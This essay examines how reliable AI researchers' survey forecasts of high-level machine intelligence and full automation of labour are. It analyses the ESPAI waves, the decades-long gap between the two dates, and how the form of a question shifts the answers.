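# How reliable are expert forecasts of high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labour?

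## The surveys and the dates they produced

In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, asks people who publish at leading AI conferences when they expect machines to reach various levels of ability. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, has run four waves, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's method, posted in October 2025, Grace recalls that the paper on the first wave was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017.

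AI researchers are an obvious group to ask because they know the technology and have watched it develop, but they are not trained forecasters. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), which covers the 2022 and 2023 survey waves, warns against treating their predictions as a reliable guide to the truth and presents them as one piece of evidence among others.

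The fourth wave took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. The survey asks about the end point of automation in two ways. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) is the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers' pooled answers gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2042 and FAOL an even chance by 2098. This odd gap between the two dates appears throughout the series.

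An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see which occupation could remain unautomated for another 56 years. If HLMI guarantees FAOL, then FAOL must be at least as probable as HLMI by any given year, and its date should be the same or earlier. In the surveys, it is later. No single respondent need have contradicted themselves, because AI Impacts asked different people the two questions, but both groups came from the same pool of researchers and their combined answers are inconsistent. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports that the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large and think that differences in definition and wording may explain part of it.

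### What a 50% date is

A forecast of this kind is a curve that gives, for each year, the probability that the event will have happened by the end of that year. Statisticians call this curve a cumulative distribution function. It starts near zero and never falls, because an event that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050.

Each respondent in the survey supplies three pairs of a year and a probability, and the analysts fit a continuous curve to them (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). For example, a respondent in 2024 might give HLMI a 10% chance by 2034, a 50% chance by 2049 and a 90% chance by 2084. Her curve would run through or close to those points. Her answers imply a 40% chance that HLMI arrives between 2034 and 2049, and a 10% chance that it arrives after 2084 or never. Her 50% date, the year by which she thinks HLMI is as likely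 as not to have arrived, is 2049.

To get one forecast from many people, the AI Impacts team takes the mean of everyone's probability for each year. The resulting curve is the aggregate forecast, and its 50% date is the year in which the mean reaches one half. A 50% date of 2042 could come from a group in which everyone thought the odds of HLMI by then were even, or from a group split between people who are nearly sure of it and people who think it nearly impossible. It does not mean that half of the researchers expect HLMI by 2042. Respondents' actual forecasts vary widely. The band of statistical uncertainty is narrower around the 2023 curve than around the 2022 curve, but Grace and colleagues point out that this is because the larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the average view, not because the researchers had moved closer to one another.

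The 50% date also leaves out how early the event might come. In the 2023 survey, the forecast probability of HLMI reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. Someone planning for the worst would care more about the 10% date, which the headline omits.

Both definitions concern feasibility (whether a machine could be built to do the work) rather than adoption (whether anyone uses it), and respondents are instructed to think about feasibility. An economy could therefore reach FAOL with most people still in their jobs, because employers had not bought the machines, customers preferred people, or the law required human workers. The 2098 date is a forecast of when engineers could build such machines, though the name "full automation of labour" makes it easy to mistake for the year when paid work ends.

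Even a 2026 review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, applies the wrong definition to ESPAI's HLMI dates. It describes HLMI as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, a much weaker definition that comes from an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first ESPAI wave, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues say they started from that definition and deliberately made it more demanding. Their version requires machines to do all tasks, not just most professions, and to do them both better and more cheaply than humans.

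### The four waves

For the 2016 wave, the team wrote to everyone who had published the year before at NIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. The 2022 wave used the same two conferences (NIPS had by then become NeurIPS). In 2023 the team added three more conferences and a journal, which is the main reason the number of respondents nearly quadrupled. For 2024 the team invited people who had published at the same six venues in 2023, and analysed 1,580 responses after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

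The questions stayed very similar throughout, but every wave started from a new list of recent authors, so the series is not a panel that follows the same people over time. A change from one wave to the next can come from researchers changing their minds or from different researchers replying.

| Wave | Fieldwork | Respondents | HLMI, 10% date | HLMI, 50% date | FAOL, 10% date | FAOL, 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
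| 2016 | 3 May to 28 June 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 (or 2059) | – | 2164 |
| 2023 | 5 to 24 October 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |
| 2024 | December 2024 | 1,580 | – | 2042 | – | 2098 |

The first three rows come from the two papers by Grace and her co-authors. The 2024 figures are second-hand, from a Portfolio article that gives the 50% dates but not the 10% dates. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, confirms the December 2024 fieldwork and the September publication, but not the HLMI and FAOL dates. The FAOL entry for 2022 is missing because the main text of the 2025 paper doesn't include it.

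The respondents column makes the dates look a little better supported than they are, because each person saw only part of the questionnaire. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the FAOL question, so the later date, for FAOL, rests on fewer than half as many answers.

Accounts of the survey differ slightly. For the 2022 wave, Grace and colleagues put the 50% date for HLMI at 2060, while Portfolio gives 2059. The difference probably comes from rounding. One passage in the 2025 paper describes the 2022 forecast as 37 years away, which would make it 2059. The paper does not comment on the discrepancy, but fieldwork ran through the middle of 2022, and a little over 37 years from then is close to the start of 2060.

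The FAOL date from the 2016 survey also differs slightly between papers. Grace and colleagues reported in 2017 a 50% chance of FAOL within 122 years, which gives 2138, but rounded this to 120 years in their abstract. The later paper gives 2136, presumably from the rounded figure, though a two-year difference hardly matters in a forecast of more than a century.

Between 2016 and 2024, the 50% date for HLMI moved 19 years earlier, from 2061 to 2042. Portfolio instead counts the time from the survey to that date, which fell by 27 years, from 45 to 18. Both figures are correct, but the second includes the eight years that passed between the surveys, which would have shortened the wait even if nobody had changed their view. The 19-year figure is therefore the better measure of whether researchers revised their opinion.

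The forecasts also changed unevenly. The HLMI date moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier in the roughly fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and another five years earlier in the next fourteen months. The FAOL date first moved later, from 2138 to 2164, then 48 years earlier in 2023 and a further 18 years earlier in 2024. Grace and colleagues tested the 2023 drops among respondents who had named years for given probabilities and found both statistically significant (p = .0001 for HLMI and p = .0052 for FAOL).

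The 10% dates were slightly later in the 2023 survey than in the 2016 survey, which complicates the usual account that the forecasts keep getting earlier. For HLMI, the 10% date was 2025 in the first wave, 2029 in the second and 2027 in the third. For FAOL, it moved from 2036 to 2037 between 2016 and 2023. The 50% dates moved earlier over the same period, and the gap between the 10% and 50% dates for HLMI shrank from 36 years to 20.

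The first of these 10% dates has passed, and machines still cannot do every task better and more cheaply than people. This is very weak evidence against the 2016 respondents' forecasts, because even when 10% dates are well calibrated, nine out of ten pass without the event.

### Bias, learning and optimism

The reliability of the 2042 and 2098 dates depends first on how much they reflect the survey's methods. The survey team chose what event to describe, whether to name a year and ask for a probability or give a probability and ask for a year, how to combine the answers, and whom to invite. None of these choices affects AI itself, yet the choice between asking about tasks and asking about occupations shifts the 50% date in the latest wave by 56 years, about three times as far as the HLMI date has moved since the survey began.

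That comparison casts more doubt on the dates than on the trend. If a way of asking adds the same number of years in every wave, subtracting one wave from another cancels the effect, and the change between waves can still be informative even if the dates are off. But the number of years added does not appear to be constant. The gap between the two 50% dates was 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024.

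Even if part of the movement is real, the earlier dates could reflect either bias or learning. The 2016 respondents may have had a late bias, a systematic tendency to predict arrival too late, which later respondents corrected as they watched systems improve. Or the later respondents may have picked up an early bias, a systematic tendency to predict arrival too soon, during an excited period in their field. Both explanations fit the sequence 2061, 2060, 2047, 2042, so we can't tell from the dates alone which is right.

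There is a long-standing suspicion that forecasts of human-level AI are too early. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a "moving horizon" pattern, which Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found in a limited set of historical predictions. People tend to place human-level AI some 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they make the forecast. The first two ESPAI waves do not fit this pattern, with HLMI forecast to be 45 and then about 37 years away, but the next two do, at 24 and 18 years. The later forecasts may reflect the same habit, but researchers who had correctly judged that HLMI was about 20 years away would give the same answers.

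Nobody can score these forecasts directly because HLMI has not arrived, and according to the same review, experts have no track record on this prediction. The nearest substitute is to score the survey's forecasts of narrow milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay, because some of the predicted dates have already passed.

Writers on these surveys use "optimism" in two senses, which causes confusion. The review remarks that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. The concern there is a bias towards early dates, because people who believe in a technology join the field and then predict quick success. Grace and colleagues use "net optimists" for the 68% of their 2023 respondents who thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones. This second kind of optimism has no necessary link to dates, since a researcher can expect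 HLMI within ten years and still dread it.

Forecast dates for HLMI and expectations about its outcomes have not moved together in the surveys. Between 2016 and 2022, the median probability that respondents gave to an extremely good long-run outcome fell from 20% to 10%, while the HLMI date barely changed. Between 2022 and 2023, the date moved 13 years earlier, but the median probability stayed at 10%. By the next wave, the date had moved another five years earlier. Portfolio reports that the median answer to a general question about AI causing human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, had by then risen from 5% to 10%. In what follows, "optimism" about dates means only predicting that machines will arrive earlier than they do.

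## Asking about tasks or about occupations

AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents either the HLMI question or the FAOL question, so the two groups should differ only by chance. The gap of decades between their forecasts must therefore come from the questions. The table compares the wording that Grace and colleagues used in 2022 and 2023.

| | HLMI question | FAOL question |
|---|---|---|
| What machines must be able to do | "every task" | "all occupations" |
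| Standard | "better and more cheaply than human workers" | the same |
| Human help | none ("unaided machines") | none ("unaided machines") |
| What to leave out | aspects of tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury | the same, for occupations |
| Feasibility or adoption | "Think feasibility, not adoption" | the same |
| State of the world | science continues "without major negative disruption" | no assumption |
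| Occupations the respondent dates first | none | four named occupations, then one of the respondent's own choosing |

Read literally, "every task" covers more than "all occupations". It includes everything people do for pay and arguably many unpaid activities, such as raising their own children. The FAOL text also uses "task" to mean a whole occupation. In that sense, surgery is one large task, so a machine that can do every task can do surgery.

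The verbs also differ slightly. HLMI requires that machines "can accomplish" every task, which suggests the machines exist, whereas the last sentence of the FAOL text only requires that they "could be built". If respondents noticed this at all, it should have made FAOL seem easier to meet and brought its date forward. Neither question requires a single machine to do everything, so a different machine for each task or occupation would be enough.

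The published wording of the HLMI and FAOL questions gives little detail about what "feasible" means. The survey defines the term more precisely for its 39 narrow tasks: a task is feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get a machine to do it within a year, if the lab chose to. Without a similar definition for HLMI and FAOL, one respondent might call surgery automatable once a prototype has outperformed surgeons in a single hospital, while another might wait until a manufacturer could sell the machine for less than it costs to employ a surgeon.

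### The size of the contradiction

The contradiction between the two dates remains even if an occupation is more than a bundle of separate tasks. A head teacher does many separate things, but she also coordinates them, decides which matters most that day and takes the blame when something goes wrong. Coordinating them is itself a task, so if machines can't do it as well as she can, HLMI has not arrived. Grace and colleagues are slightly more cautious, concluding that reaching HLMI seems either to imply that FAOL has already happened or to suggest that it is close.

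| Wave | Years to HLMI (50%) | Years to FAOL (50%) | Gap in years | FAOL wait as a multiple of HLMI wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 45 | 122 | 77 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 38 | 142 | 104 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 24 | 93 | 69 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 18 | 74 | 56 | 4.1 |

The number of years between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts has fallen since 2022, but the expected wait for FAOL has grown relative to the wait for HLMI in every wave. Respondents expected FAOL to take almost three times as long as HLMI in 2016, and about four times as long in 2024. The smaller gap in the latest wave is therefore poor evidence that researchers are starting to treat the two events as one.

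The two forecasts are much closer at their early ends. The dates by which they gave a 10% chance were 11 years apart in 2016 and 10 years apart in 2023. Most of the disagreement is about how long full automation might take if it does not come soon.

The survey also has the least data on that part of the curve. Half of the respondents give probabilities for set years, usually no more than 50 years ahead, so for them a 50% date 93 years away comes from extending a fitted curve far past their last answer. The 2016 answers are evidence against the curve-fitting having created the gap, because the other respondents in that wave named years themselves and still put full automation about a century away. Grace and colleagues report that these respondents' median answers for FAOL were 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for a 50% chance and 200 years for a 90% chance. The round numbers suggest that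 they were guessing at an order of magnitude.

### The forecast for AI researchers

Before they reach the FAOL question, respondents say when four occupations will become fully automatable: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. The AI researcher forecast tests consistency with the HLMI forecast better than the FAOL forecast does. It concerns a single job, done mostly at a desk, that respondents know better than any other, and few customers would insist on a human for its own sake. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could do AI research, so the date for AI researchers should be no later than the HLMI date.

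In 2016, respondents expected the automation of all occupations to come much later than HLMI. Grace and colleagues break the forecasts down by where respondents took their first degree. Those who had studied in North America put HLMI 74 years away, the automation of AI research 124 years away and the automation of all occupations 169 years away. Those who had studied in Asia put the same three events 30, 109 and 104 years away.

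The Asian figures contain a second contradiction, because in them AI research becomes automatable about five years after every occupation does. The same people gave both forecasts, so the difference between the HLMI and FAOL groups can't explain it. The group must have been small, since only a subset of the 352 respondents got the occupation questions, and five years is probably noise at that distance. Still, the contradiction is a reason not to read much into the exact year of any forecast a century out.

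More importantly, much of the delay between HLMI and FAOL already appears in forecasts for a single occupation, AI researcher. In the North American figures, the forecast for automating that job falls about halfway between the forecasts for HLMI and FAOL. In the Asian figures, it is at least as late as the forecast for FAOL. A good explanation of the gap therefore has to apply to a single desk job as well as to the whole economy.

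The inconsistency remained in 2023, though since 2016 the forecast for AI researchers had moved earlier and those for truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople had moved later. The forecast for AI researchers was still later than those for all 39 narrow tasks, including solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Respondents put solving such a problem 27 years away, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. HLMI was 24 years away, so the forecast for AI researchers was later than that for HLMI as well.

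Respondents seem to expect machines to do every task three years before they do the mathematics task. This looks like the same mistake, but it is not strictly a contradiction, because machines could be better than people at everything people can do and still fail to solve a problem that no mathematician has solved. That explanation does not work for AI research, because thousands of people already do it for a living.

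### Explanations for the gap

To the extent that HLMI and FAOL are the same event, Grace and colleagues would call the gap a framing effect, a change in answers caused by how a question is asked. They also say that respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the survey team does. They point to two other differences between the questions: the assumption about undisrupted science and the series of occupation questions before FAOL.

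The assumption about science is the easiest to test with the published numbers. Without it, FAOL respondents might have allowed for a war, a pandemic or a ban on AI research and given later dates. Linear interpolation between the 10% and 50% dates for HLMI in the 2023 survey gives a probability of about 30% by 2037, compared with 10% for FAOL. If disruption were the whole explanation, respondents would have to expect it to stop two-thirds of the cases in which machines would otherwise have been ready within those fourteen years. None of their other answers is that pessimistic. Their median probability of AI causing human extinction or a comparable loss of human power was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. The missing assumption may have contributed a little, but it can't explain most of a 69-year gap.

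Respondents may also have been misled by the name "full automation of labour" (FAOL) and answered about adoption, despite the instruction. After testing its questions, the survey team thought this misreading was possible. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes this mistake when it says that FAOL "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", which is the opposite of what the question says. Anyone who answered about adoption would have had good reason to give a later date, because adoption can lag far behind capability. NDTV's *All Humans Will Become Unemployable* cites an estimate by the AI company Anthropic that language models could in theory help with 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, while actual use covers 33%.

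But respondents seem to have had feasibility in mind when they answered about individual occupations. In 2016 they expected AI to outperform truck drivers by 2027 and retail workers by 2031, which would be surprisingly early dates for human drivers and shop assistants to disappear. Respondents also give their forecast for AI researchers before they reach the question about full automation of labour, and that forecast is already decades later than the one for HLMI. Confusion with adoption could explain some of the gap between the forecasts for AI researchers and full automation of labour, but it is a much less convincing explanation for the gap between HLMI and AI researchers.

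Some work may not be automated because people prefer a human priest, nurse or judge, for example, even to a better and cheaper machine. Both questions include an instruction to set such preferences aside, with the same example of a juror, so these preferences could produce a gap only if FAOL respondents ignored the instruction more often. That is plausible, because thinking about an occupation makes people picture a worker and the people she deals with, unlike thinking about an abstract task. But this explains little about forecasts for automating the job of AI researcher, since employers in that field mostly want results.

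Another possible explanation is physical work. Respondents might have taken "task" to mean something a computer does and "occupation" to include lifting, cutting and carrying, in which case the extra decades would be a forecast about robotics. The survey team thought this possible too. However, the survey's own list of tasks includes folding laundry and installing the wiring in a house. In 2016, respondents from every region for which Grace and colleagues give figures also expected machines to replace surgeons, who work with their hands, in 31 to 46 years, but AI researchers only in 80 to 124 years.

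The questions that come before FAOL probably matter more. After the four named occupations, respondents have to think of an existing occupation that they expect to be among the last to become automatable, and estimate when that will happen, before they answer about all occupations. A respondent who has just decided that, say, mountain rescue won't be automatable until 2120 can hardly put FAOL in 2050. HLMI respondents get no such prompt, so they may read "every task" as "machines are about as capable as people" and never think about the hardest tasks.

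If so, the FAOL date might be the better considered of the two. All occupations are automated only when the last one is, and the prompt makes people work out the date that way. It is just as possible that the prompt makes their dates too late, because people who picture one difficult job in detail see every obstacle to automating it and none of the unknown advances that might remove those obstacles. The survey can't show which happened. The named occupations alone probably pull answers both earlier and later, since truck driver and retail salesperson have early dates and AI researcher has a late one.

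Earlier questions about narrow tasks do not explain the 77-year gap in the 2016 wave, because that questionnaire put the HLMI and FAOL questions near the beginning and the narrow tasks well after them. If the narrow tasks had come first, a similar effect could in principle have made the HLMI date too early. Respondents who had just dated a few tasks such as playing a computer game or transcribing speech might take "every task" to mean everything of that sort.

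Even without examples, people may think of a task as something small and well specified. "Write a program that sorts this list" fits that description, while "Find out something about machine learning that nobody knows" is closer to a career. If respondents understood HLMI as skill at tasks like the first, they could, without contradicting themselves, expect it decades before machines can take over a whole occupation, where much of the work is deciding what to do. This explanation best fits the forecasts for automating AI research, which needs little physical skill but leaves a great deal unspecified. It also means that the 2042 date may describe something well short of HLMI as defined. The explanation remains a conjecture because it depends on how respondents understood the word "task".

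One explanation is that respondents have no settled view and make up an answer to fit each question. Some evidence supports this. In 2023, respondents who gave probabilities for set years put HLMI 34 years away, while those who gave years for set probabilities put the same event 17 years away. The FAOL date has also moved between waves, first later and then much earlier. But if respondents were only guessing, the pooled forecast should sometimes have put HLMI after FAOL, and in four waves it never has. A lack of firm views makes respondents easier to influence, and something in the FAOL questions consistently leads them to give later dates than for HLMI.

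Grace and colleagues also estimated timelines indirectly, by asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it, and extending that rate into the future. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This gives the earlier date some support, but less than it seems to, because HLMI covers every task, including those in areas that progress more slowly than the median.

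Random assignment rules out the possibility that sceptics happened to get one question and enthusiasts the other. But it doesn't show which part of the FAOL question makes the difference, because everyone who got that question also saw the occupation list and the hardest-job prompt, and none of them were given the assumption about science. To separate these, AI Impacts could split the FAOL group at random, giving one half the assumption and the other half no occupations to think about first. With the 774 people who answered about FAOL in 2023, each version would still have had nearly 400 answers, more than the whole 2016 survey. AI Impacts could also ask some people both questions, and ask those who gave different dates, such as 2045 for every task and 2100 for every occupation, to explain why.

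### How the two dates reach the public

AI Impacts reports the later date openly. The abstracts of both papers by Grace and her co-authors give HLMI and FAOL together. When AI Impacts announced the 2023 results, it said human-level performance had come one to five decades closer, a range wide enough to include both questions. For the latest wave, the title of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* includes the phrase "sooner than we thought", which is true of both dates and doesn't single out either.

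Most outside accounts of the survey mention only HLMI. PYMNTS's headline, for example, was *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*. VentureBeat put HLMI in its headline and mentioned FAOL further down, defining it as the point when "an occupation" becomes fully automatable, which is the survey's definition for a single occupation. By that definition, automating truck driving alone would count as FAOL, and the 2116 date would make no sense.

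Some news outlets that give both dates explain the gap with a reason that did not come from the survey. ViveUSA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?* reports 2047 and 2116 and attributes to the scientists a prediction that machines could surpass people at any task without all jobs disappearing at once. The idea is sensible, but respondents were not forecasting when jobs would disappear, and the researchers who ran the survey say they can't explain the difference. Portfolio handles the gap better by telling its readers that the result depends on the question.

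The same survey can leave readers with very different impressions, depending on which date is reported. An even chance that machines will outperform people at everything by 2047 suggests a change within the working life of someone now starting a career, while an even chance that machines will be able to do every job by 2116 suggests a change in her grandchildren's lifetime. Readers who see only the 2047 date will also think the researchers' view is much firmer than it is, because the 2116 date is the best evidence of how easily that view shifts.

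### Choosing between the dates

The HLMI date is more useful for tracking how researchers' expectations change, because more people answer the question and the result varies less from wave to wave. The question is also closer to what most other forecasts of human-level AI are about. But the same pool of researchers puts the automation of its own profession later, which is a reason for caution in quoting the HLMI date as the year when machines will be able to do everything.

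FAOL forecasts suit questions about the last jobs to become automatable, such as whether a society should plan for a time when no human skill is worth paying for. Their 50% date is too unstable to treat as a prediction of a particular year. It is more useful as evidence that many researchers, once they think about particular occupations, doubt that machines will be able to do all of them this century. It can't be used to predict unemployment in the next decade or two. A government that wants to know about truck drivers should use the forecast for truck drivers, then estimate separately how fast haulage firms would buy the machines.

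The AI-researcher date is more relevant than either headline figure for someone whose main worry is AI that can improve AI. For readers who want a single number, Adamczewski pools the HLMI and FAOL answers from 2023 into one forecast with a 50% date of 2073, a year that neither group gave. People who have to prepare for an early arrival have less need to choose between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, because the 10% dates for both events are soon enough to affect plans made now.

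## Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts asks about timing in two ways, so some respondents answer the HLMI question with a probability and others with a year. In a fixed-years question, respondents are given a year and estimate the probability that the event will happen by then. In a fixed-probabilities question, they are given a probability and estimate the year by which the event is that likely to have happened. AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent one form and uses it for all of their timing questions.

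The questionnaire for the 2022 wave, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), contains four versions of the main question.

| | Fixed-probabilities form | Fixed-years form |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Years until "a 10% probability of HLMI existing", then 50% and 90% | "How likely is it that HLMI exists" in 10, 20 and 40 years |
| FAOL | Years until full automation, with a small (10%), even (50%) and high (90%) chance | Chance of full automation within 10, 20 and 50 years |

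Grace and colleagues explain that the 40 in the HLMI question comes from an earlier survey, which used it by mistake instead of 50, and that they kept it so that the waves would stay comparable. Unlike the HLMI question, the FAOL question also attaches words to its percentages. A respondent who thinks of 70% as already a "high chance" might therefore give an earlier year for FAOL than if the question had used 90% alone.

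### One belief, two questions

F(t) is the probability a person gives to HLMI arriving within t years. Respondents give F(10), F(20) and F(40) in the fixed-years form, and the values of t at which F(t) equals 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 in the fixed-probabilities form. Both sets of answers are points on the same curve, so someone with a settled belief should give the same forecast in either form.

Suppose that on Monday a researcher gives HLMI a 5% chance within 10 years, 15% within 20 and 35% within 40. On Tuesday she gets the other form and says the chance will reach 10% in 10 years, 50% in 25 and 90% in 60. Anything that arrives within 25 years also arrives within 40, so she can't consistently give the shorter period a 50% chance and the longer one 35%.

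She would also lose money by betting on both sets of answers. A ticket that pays $1 if HLMI arrives within 25 years is worth 50 cents to her by Tuesday's answers, and one that pays $1 if HLMI does not arrive within 40 years is worth 65 cents by Monday's. If she buys both at those prices, she spends $1.15, and at most one can pay out, so she loses at least 15 cents.

This researcher is invented, because each ESPAI respondent sees only one form. AI Impacts can only compare the groups that got each form. But it assigned people to the groups at random, so a large difference between the groups' forecasts must come from the form.

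### How far apart the answers are

In 2023, people who were asked to name years put HLMI 17 years away, while people who were asked for probabilities by fixed years put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues had also found later dates with the fixed-years form in 2016 and 2022. Even the 34-year forecast was shorter than the pooled 2022 forecast of 37 years, so the question form does not explain the sharp move between those two surveys.

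The first wave, in 2016, gave only weak evidence that asking for a year and asking for a probability produce different forecasts. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee pointed out in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) that no statistical analysis supported the claim. Baobao Zhang and colleagues provided one with a survey they ran later in 2019.

For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues wrote to all 2,652 authors who had published at the 2018 ICML and NeurIPS conferences, and 524 (20%) responded. Most of the fieldwork took place between 16 September and 13 October 2019, but the team sent out a corrected version in March 2020 because a technical error had removed questions from some copies. Many people skipped the forecasting questions, and a few gave probabilities that fell over time or nonsensical answers. That left 289 usable forecasts of human-level machine intelligence,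 a somewhat easier target than ESPAI's HLMI. Respondents gave either the probability of reaching it within 10, 20 and 50 years or the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Their pooled forecast gave a 50% chance by 2060.

The team used three linear regressions to find out what predicted a person's forecast. They fitted a curve to each set of three answers, took from it the number of years to a 50% chance, and used its logarithm as the outcome. One regression used demographic facts such as gender and the region of a respondent's first degree. Another used professional facts, including citations and familiarity with AI safety. The last used all of these, plus the form of the question and the respondent's view of how good or bad the technology would be for humanity.

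In the combined regression, the coefficient for the fixed-probabilities form was −0.570, with a standard error of 0.195. Because the outcome is a logarithm, this corresponds to a ratio of e^(−0.570), or about 0.57. Other things being equal, people who named years gave timelines about 43% shorter than people who gave probabilities did. The paper's text says "57% shorter", apparently because the coefficient itself was read as a percentage. The standard error is compatible with anything from about 17% to 61% shorter, which includes the 50% difference in ESPAI's 2023 wave.

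Zhang and colleagues also write in the text that the form was the only significant predictor in this regression, but their table marks a first degree in Asia as significant at the 5% level. They ask anyone citing the results to add that none of them would survive Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence when researchers test many predictors at once. This caveat weakens the result for region more than the result for form, because the form was an experimental condition, earlier results gave the team reason to expect an effect in this direction, and Grace and colleagues found the same effect again in two later waves.

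These comparisons all depend partly on fitted curves, but the difference is just as clear in the raw answers. Zhang's team also questioned 49 people who had taken part in the 2016 wave, using ESPAI's own definition of HLMI. Among the 27 who named years, the median answer for a 50% chance was 40 years. If their beliefs were typical of the whole group, the median probability for 40 years should be about 50%, but among the 22 who gave probabilities it was 10%. For 20 years ahead, the figures were 10% from those naming years and 4% from those giving probabilities. The groups are small, but rounding or the choice of curve can't easily explain a difference between 50% and 10%.

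The effect on FAOL is harder to express in years. The latest year in the fixed-years version is decades before the pooled 50% date, so a date calculated from those answers alone would be mostly extrapolation. The 2016 results suggest an effect in the same direction. Respondents who named years gave a median of 100 years, compared with 122 years in the pooled forecast, which also included respondents who gave probabilities. The comparison is rough because the first figure is a median of individual answers and the second comes from an average of fitted curves.

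### Why the form might matter

Zhang and colleagues leave the cause to future research, and neither they nor Grace and colleagues report an experiment that isolates a cause. Still, the published answers fit some explanations better than others.

An obvious possible explanation is anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. A fixed-years question shows respondents several time spans, and they may treat the shortest as soon and the longest as far off, whatever the actual lengths. Zhang's survey provides an accidental test of this in its questions about narrow milestones, such as writing a history essay that would earn a high grade. In 2016 the fixed-years questions about milestones had offered 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2019 the team changed these to 1, 5 and 10.

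| Years until a 50% chance of a good history essay (medians) | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents who named years | 7 | 10 |
| Respondents who gave probabilities | 20 | 5 |

People who gave probabilities expected the essay much later than people who named years when the list was longer, but sooner when it was shorter. Other milestones show a similar reversal. In 2016 the medians from the fixed-years form were clearly later for 11 of the 20 milestones and clearly earlier for two. In 2019 they were clearly earlier for 10 of 22 and clearly later for a few. The remaining milestones were tied or too close to rank from the medians.

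Each of these medians comes from fewer than 30 people, and nobody designed the change as a test. The 2019 survey's questions were also about when a milestone would be "achieved and made public", rather than when it would be feasible, and some of the tasks were reworded. But those changes affected both forms, so they do not easily explain why the order of the two forms' results reversed. The years offered in the question probably influence the answers.

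It is less clear that this explains the HLMI result, where the fixed-years forecast is the later of the two. If people treated the last year on the list as far off, they should give HLMI a high probability of arriving within 40 years, which would make the fixed-years forecast too early.

Respondents may instead be anchoring on their own first answer. Someone first asked how likely HLMI is within 10 years may answer 1%, then raise that figure too little for 20 and 40 years. Someone first asked for the year by which HLMI has a 10% chance of arriving has to think about how soon it could plausibly arrive, and may then choose a year too close to that one for a 50% chance. The first person would end up with a late forecast and the second with an early one. AI Impacts could check this by reversing the order of the years or probabilities for some respondents.

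The fixed-probabilities form poses a different problem for people who doubt that HLMI will ever arrive. A respondent who thinks the chance will never rise above 30% can answer the fixed-years form with 2%, 5% and 10% without saying anything about the distant future. The question on the fixed-probabilities form is how many years it will take for the chance to reach 50%, which assumes that it will. She can write "never" or name a year she doesn't believe in.

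Some respondents do refuse to name an ordinary year. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked for the years by which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and 15 of the 164 people who completed their survey gave at least one answer above 5,000 years, which the team took to mean "never". In ESPAI, Grace and colleagues replace answers such as "never" and "infinity" with 100 million years. Neither survey can show how many doubters named an ordinary year anyway. This explanation fits the HLMI answers well, because it is easier to doubt that machines will ever do everything than that they will ever write a decent history essay.

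Respondents don't seem very reluctant to name remote years, although a general reluctance would also make the fixed-probabilities dates earlier. Their 2016 answers for FAOL ran to a century or more, and among the people Zhang's team questioned again in 2019, the mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was 625 years.

Rounding is a weak explanation for the difference. People who name years favour numbers such as 10, 20, 50 and 100, but rounding to these could make a forecast earlier or later. People who give probabilities may write 50% when they mean "I don't know". If they consider the event unlikely within 40 years, this would raise their stated probability and make the forecast earlier, whereas asking for probabilities produces later forecasts.

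Small percentages may cause more trouble, because few people have a feel for the difference between 1% and 0.01%. Grace and colleagues mention an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked, and were much lower when they saw example odds of unlikely events. The experiment did not involve dates, and Grace and colleagues think AI researchers' training in numbers might protect them from the largest of these effects. But someone estimating the chance of HLMI within 10 years faces a similar problem and sees no example odds.

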